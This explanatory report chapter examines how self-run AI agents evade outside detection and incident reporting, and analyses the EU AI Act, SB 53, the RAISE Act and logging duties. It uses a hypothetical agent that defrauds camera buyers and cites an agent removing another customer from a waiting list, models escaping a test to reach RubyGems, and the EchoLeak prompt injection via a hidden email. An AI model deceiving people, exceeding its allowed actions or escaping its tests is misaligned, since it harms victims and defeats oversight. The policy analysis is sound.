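Most of these methods work for some agents and fail completely for others. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four types of deployment and ask what an outside investigator could observe in each using open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain.

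| Type of deployment | Who holds the detailed records | What an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation runs an agent for its own use in the cloud | The organisation and the model company | Records exposed by mistake; leaks from tools that staff use without permission |
| A vendor builds an agent into a product that many clients use | The vendor; clients get a filtered view | The vendor's general security record; published lists of software components |
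| Agent software runs locally and calls a hosted model | The operator, with prompts and outputs also at the model company | Connections to known model companies |
| Agent software and model both run locally | The operator | Flaws in code that the agent contributes to public projects; accidental leaks |

They also sort the evidence into three tiers. The open tier includes public code repositories and databases of AI incidents, which anyone can search. The semi-open tier requires access to a platform or network. An internet provider, for example, can see which addresses a customer's computer contacts. The closed tier includes prompts, tool requests and internal logs, which investigators can reach only with the owner's permission, a legal order or physical access to the machine. The closed tier contains the most useful evidence and the open tier the least.

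Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outsiders can observe less as agents move onto local machines. This is clearest for a fully local agent, which they say leaves almost no external traces. But they also call an organisation's cloud agent "almost entirely opaque" to an outsider under normal conditions, so someone with only public information learns almost nothing about either. The hybrid type is easier to observe than the cloud type because its ordinary operation produces traffic to a model company, although a network provider can see this traffic much better than the public can.

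The conclusion makes more sense for investigators with legal powers. A court could order a cloud company, a vendor or a model company to hand over records, and the user might be unable to delete them first. With a fully local agent, the court would have to find the operator and seize the computer. The public therefore loses little information when an agent moves onto a local machine, but the move leaves regulators without a company to ask for records.

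Of the study's 14 interviews, only four inform the chapter on deployment types and traces. One interviewee considered traffic to model companies the most reliable sign of an agent, but another thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both increasingly use the same devices and websites. That expert recommended investigating harmful behaviour the same way whether a person or an agent is responsible. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual activity automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-written lists of known attack patterns had worked better.

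Agents may nonetheless have recognisable habits. A machine-learning engineer suggested that they tend to favour certain web addresses and cloud companies, or leave odd traces such as emoji in a server's status messages. Researchers could compile these habits and check suspicious servers against them. But Bollinger and colleagues give round-the-clock activity a low value for detection because it is easy to imitate, which is a reason for caution about the 59 hours of regular activity that Shambaugh found on GitHub.

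On a consumer device, even these clues may not help. The software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent leaves the same traces as its owner, because both use the same hardware, browser and internet connection.

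## Reporting to regulators and others when the record is scattered

If outsiders can barely observe a self-run agent, regulators will usually learn of the harm it causes only when somebody tells them. For that to happen, someone has to notice the harm, have a record of it, know they have a duty or reason to report it, identify the agent and be legally free to share the data. A company that runs an agent as a service can do all of this itself, but with a self-run agent the work may be split among several people who have never met.

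Suppose a hobbyist in Ghent downloads an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters and runs it as an agent on his gaming computer. He tells it to make money by trading second-hand cameras online, then leaves it alone for a month. The agent starts taking deposits for cameras it does not have, and 60 buyers lose €150 each, €9,000 in total.

### Where the chain breaks

| Step | If a company had run the agent | With the hobbyist's agent |
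|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Automated checks or complaints could alert the company | Buyers notice that no camera has arrived, but not that an agent sold it |
| Hold the record | The company may have logs | Transcripts are on his computer, messages at the marketplace and payments at the bank |
| Know about reporting | The company has lawyers | He has probably never thought about it |
| Identify the agent | The company can look up the account and model version | Only he knows which model and software he used |
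| Share the data | Contracts and privacy law set limits | Transcripts contain buyers' details and may incriminate him |

A buyer would probably complain to the marketplace, which would close the seller's account, and perhaps to the police. Both would treat the case as ordinary fraud, so everyone could act sensibly without anyone reporting an incident involving AI.

A report requires all five steps to succeed, so the losses at each step compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of incidents would lead to a report (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If people recognised an agent's involvement only 10% of the time and the other four steps were unchanged, the share would fall to about 4% (0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.04).

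Some victims may not know they have lost anything. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task, and could not reverse the change. A customer in that position might assume the list was long.

Agents could in theory report each other. Euronews' *Neue Hotline* (2026) describes a hotline for agents to report other agents' misconduct. But the operator of a self-run agent decides which tools it has and could easily leave out access to the hotline.

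### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The hobbyist could be a deployer because he uses the agent himself. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and a separate provision exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is "purely personal". But he wanted to make money, so he may not qualify for either exception. He may also be a provider, which includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use.

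Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the hobbyist's agent had complied, buyers could have told the police that an AI system had cheated them, but a deliberate fraudster has a strong reason to ignore the rule.

Otherwise the hobbyist's role makes little difference, because the duties to keep an AI system's logs and report its serious incidents apply only to high-risk systems. According to a document from the Council of the EU, Article 6 of the Act and two annexes define which systems are high-risk. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas, such as employment and education, but does not cover trading cameras.

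The Act also bans AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban might cover an agent built for fraud, which was already a crime, but it doesn't require anyone to report the agent.

### Logs and incident reports for high-risk systems

A recruitment agency in Ghent that ran its own agent to rank job applicants would have a high-risk system. Deployers and providers of such systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agency ran everything on its own server, it would control the logs and have to keep them, and the developer of the agent software would have none.

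The Act therefore does not depend on a central log. However, if the agency divided the work among several companies' models, its duty would not extend to records that only those companies held. An investigator would have to find the separate records and combine them.

A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to somebody's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the recruitment agency had built the agent itself, it might be both deployer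 and provider, and would then have to report the incident to the authority as the provider.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Incident reporting depends on the same classification, so it will probably be delayed too.

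### When the developer of an open model must report

The EU AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. Developers of open-source models are also exempt from some documentation duties, unless the models are general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

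The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the hobbyist's model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly half the threshold, so the model's developer would probably have no duty to report the fraud, although the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

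The developer of a larger model would have this duty, but might not know there was anything to report. It has no logs from the hobbyist's computer, and the buyers do not know which model cheated them. A loss of €9,000 spread over 60 people might also not count as serious harm to property.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) also finds that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They write that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers just have general cybersecurity requirements. They criticise the article on human oversight for neglecting technical measures such as automated logging. This criticism seems a little harsh, because another article requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

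### Enforcement against companies

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 people, while Fortune (2026) reported 38 additional staff. The Office can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but copies already downloaded would still work.

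A large company may fail to report an incident even when it has the records and a legal duty to report. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In September the Commission did receive an incident report about another case, according to AFP.

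Legal experts also disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market or into service. The Commission says providers of advanced models have obligations from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

The Commission has also created confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) explains. These may help with companies like OpenAI, where hundreds of people could notice a problem. The hobbyist has no employees and is the agent's only user, so only he could report a problem through them.

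### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

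SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. Three are death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The fourth, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, is the closest to the camera fraud. The law's definition of such a risk includes "theft by false pretense" by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The camera fraud is about 100,000 times too small, and the model's training used about a twentieth of the required computing power.

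SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models. A developer that released one above the law's threshold would have to report critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If nobody tells the developer what an operator's agent has done, that period may never start.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to the California law, but developers have only 72 hours to report. They will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

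| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Does it cover the camera fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider; a deployer also informs the provider and authority | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | No, because the use is not high-risk |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Probably not, because the model is too small |
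| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, because the model and the harm are too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | The frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No, for the same reasons |

The police can charge the hobbyist and seize his computer if he intended the fraud, and the buyers can sue him even if he did not. It would also be odd to report every €9,000 fraud to an office that prepares for catastrophes.

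The gap matters more when many small cases have the same cause. If 500 hobbyists' agents committed similar frauds, 30,000 victims would lose a total of €4.5 million. These duties don't require anyone to add up separate operators' cases, and the police in each town would see only a few complaints about missing cameras.

### What a useful report contains

The police file on the camera fraud might contain the advertisement, the messages and the bank details. That could be enough to find the hobbyist, but not to explain why his agent sold cameras it didn't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, which are observable failures in what an agent notices, understands, decides or does. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply a human-like mind.

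In the camera case, a system factor might be that somebody had fine-tuned the model and weakened its safety training. An investigator would need the model's history of changes to check this. A contextual factor might be an instruction to collect payment before buying stock, and checking that would require the prompts. A cognitive error might be that the agent mistook another seller's catalogue for its own. For that, the investigator would want the catalogue page the agent had read and the reasoning text it produced, although that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

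Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, basic details of the tools, and the non-sensitive parts of the activity log. Developers and deployers should also keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They could keep records longer when an agent handles purchases or people's finances, even if nothing has gone wrong.

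These recommendations are for companies, but the paper also suggests that developers ask users for diagnostic data, as many ordinary programs do. OpenClaw could, for instance, offer to send its developers a report after a failure. Such reports might miss an agent that takes €150 for a non-existent camera, because the software has not crashed and may show no sign of an error.

A self-run agent is easier to investigate in one respect. Investigators may need the same model version and settings to reconstruct an incident, and on a hosted service this can require access to proprietary systems. The hobbyist has the model on his disk, so if the police seized the computer before he changed anything, they could run the same prompts through the same model.

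Central records also don't help outsiders if the company keeps them private. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices left out information that would show exactly how and why the agent followed the instructions.

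### Telling victims, developers and researchers

Besides regulators, a report could help the buyers, who want their money back, and the model's developer, who may want to fix a flaw. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail: aggregated information, such as totals; records without details that identify users; and identifiable records. These levels might apply to the camera fraud as follows.

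| Recipient | Possible use | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Claim a refund or sue | Identifiable, but only for the seller and their own purchase |
| Police | Find the operator and other victims | Identifiable |
| Model developer | Reproduce and correct the failure | De-identified prompts, with the exact model version |
| Marketplaces and payment firms | Find linked accounts | Identifiable account details, but not the whole transcript |
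| Researchers | Compare causes across incidents | De-identified |
| The public | Learn how common such frauds are | Aggregated |

Whoever holds the records could also limit a recipient to approved searches. For totals, Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. A regulator could then learn roughly how many camera frauds occurred in a month but not whether a particular buyer was among the victims.

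Agent transcripts are harder to de-identify than most statistics. Deleting a buyer's name might still leave her street, the date of her son's graduation and the reason she wanted the camera by Friday. Somebody also has to prepare the records, and the hobbyist, who has the only full transcript, is a poor choice to decide what other people may see.

Public incident databases avoid this problem by collecting much less information. According to Ezell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on news articles and do not contain activity logs or details of the system and its tools. The camera fraud would probably appear in them only if a journalist had discovered that an agent was responsible.

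Such databases can still reveal common types of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes comparing incidents from analysing the causes of one, and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and resulted in similar injuries. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a database with little detail might group them together.

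The law can discourage even willing participants from sharing more. Confidentiality agreements may prevent a company from keeping or sharing logs, and unclear liability gives it a reason to document failures less carefully. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues also found no dedicated, secure system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations.

### Official calls for live monitoring

On 1 May 2026 the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint security guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends "live monitoring and interruption during task execution", logging by default and a unified audit log for interactions between agents. In a notice, the American cybersecurity agency CISA also recommends continuous monitoring. In July, ASD told organisations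 that their measures might include alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt an agent.

The joint guidance acknowledges that this is difficult. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, tools may operate outside the monitored system, and logs can be large and repetitive. When several agents share a task, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused an error. All these problems can occur inside one organisation, before anyone tries to combine records from several organisations.

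European officials made a similar call on 31 July, after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo (2026), in Reuters, quotes one official on the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers". This is reasonable for models that developers run themselves, but a developer cannot monitor a model that a hobbyist has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

The German technology magazine t3n (2026) says EU and US authorities are demanding real-time monitoring of agents, but common agent frameworks do not reliably supply the necessary data. "Demanding" is too strong for the Five Eyes document, which is advice to organisations. In August, ASD recommended that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but the hobbyist could ignore this without breaking any rule.

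### Voluntary standards and liability

The mildest remedy is a voluntary standard for logs, which could specify a common format, a retention period and a way to remove secrets. Agent software could follow it by default. Chan and colleagues think such standards would let people experiment before governments turn them into law. They concede that voluntary standards might miss malicious use, since fraudsters can choose not to follow them.

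Storage is a minor cost for one person. If an agent made 1,000 model calls a day and logged 60,000 characters for each, it would produce about 60 megabytes of plain text a day, or 11 gigabytes in six months. Protecting and searching that text takes more effort than storing it. The privacy objection is more serious, because a home agent's log can contain messages from relatives and strangers who never agreed to be recorded.

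Legislators could reward people who comply. Chan and colleagues point out that American regulators can take security practices into account when they fine or audit organisations under the health privacy law HIPAA. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed protecting companies from private liability if they followed good practice.

The reward for keeping an agent's log might have to be large, because the log can be evidence against the person who keeps it. Suppose the hobbyist expects a 20% chance of having to repay the €9,000 if he deletes the log and a 60% chance if he keeps it. His expected cost is €1,800 without the log and €5,400 with it. Keeping the log would save him money only if a court reduced his liability by more than two-thirds (1 − 0.2/0.6). If the log would show that an outsider had hijacked his agent, he would have good reason to keep it even without a reduction.

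Another approach is to penalise missing evidence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. This may encourage software companies to keep records. The directive would not help the camera buyers, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not money lost to fraud.

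Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* that when an agent carries out a cyberattack, it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable. Members of the European Parliament from four political groups have asked the Commission for an AI liability law. Clearer rules would help victims decide whom to sue, but a hobbyist with no savings may be unable to pay damages. The rules could also lead cautious operators to record more about other people than they need.

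### Duties for business operators only

Chan and colleagues suggest a duty on larger businesses, which would cover many operators without requiring private individuals to record their lives. Suppose a law required large firms to log their agents' payments and report serious errors. If those firms accounted for 300,000 of the million runs in the double-payment example, they would expect 30 double payments, enough to reveal a pattern even if some went unreported.

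The duty would work better for accidents than for fraud, because hobbyists would be exempt and criminals would be unlikely to register as large businesses. Firms would also have to pay for storage, security and staff to review reports, and logs of an office agent's activity might also record what employees did during the day. Limiting the duty to actions such as payments would reduce both the expense and the monitoring of employees.

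### Powers to preserve and compel records

Investigators sometimes need records that their holders don't want to hand over. Common Dreams describes a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a US federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The new agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, and Congress could create a similar duty for AI companies.

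To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would allow an investigation only after a clear trigger and confine it to the incident. The law could protect confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once. These limits partly answer the privacy objection, although a single incident may still involve thousands of users' conversations. The agency would need expensive technical staff and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

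An agency like this could have investigated OpenAI without its consent, but it would have less power over a self-run agent. A preservation order works only if investigators know whom to send it to and it arrives before the records are deleted. They might do better to start with the companies whose services the agent uses. American authorities can already require online communication and storage services to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. Since August 2026, EU authorities have been able to order similar services based in other member states to preserve data for 60 days.

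In the camera case, such an order could secure the seller's messages and login addresses at the marketplace, if the marketplace was among the services covered. It would not cover the prompts on the hobbyist's computer. To get those, the police would need his name and a warrant, and they might still not find them.

### Data-sharing among companies

Companies could also share information without waiting for a regulator. Suppose the agent had used six marketplace accounts with ten buyers each, but only one bank account. The marketplace might close each seller account separately, while the bank saw 60 ordinary payments. If the two companies compared the bank details, they would see a single operation with 60 victims. Under certain conditions, US law already protects banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering.

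One company's mistake could spread to the rest. An honest seller with a similar name could lose a marketplace account and a bank account on the same day, without learning why. Companies would need a process for correcting errors, which would add to the cost of matching the data. Large firms could also use a private exchange to exclude smaller competitors, or refuse to let them join.

A narrower exchange about model failures would need much less personal data, and could leave out the buyers' names and the hobbyist's transcripts. An operator or investigator could submit the model version, the type of tool and a short description, such as "agent accepts deposits for items it does not have". The developer could try to reproduce the failure and publish a warning for everyone who had downloaded the model. However, someone would first have to discover that an agent was responsible for the missing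 cameras.
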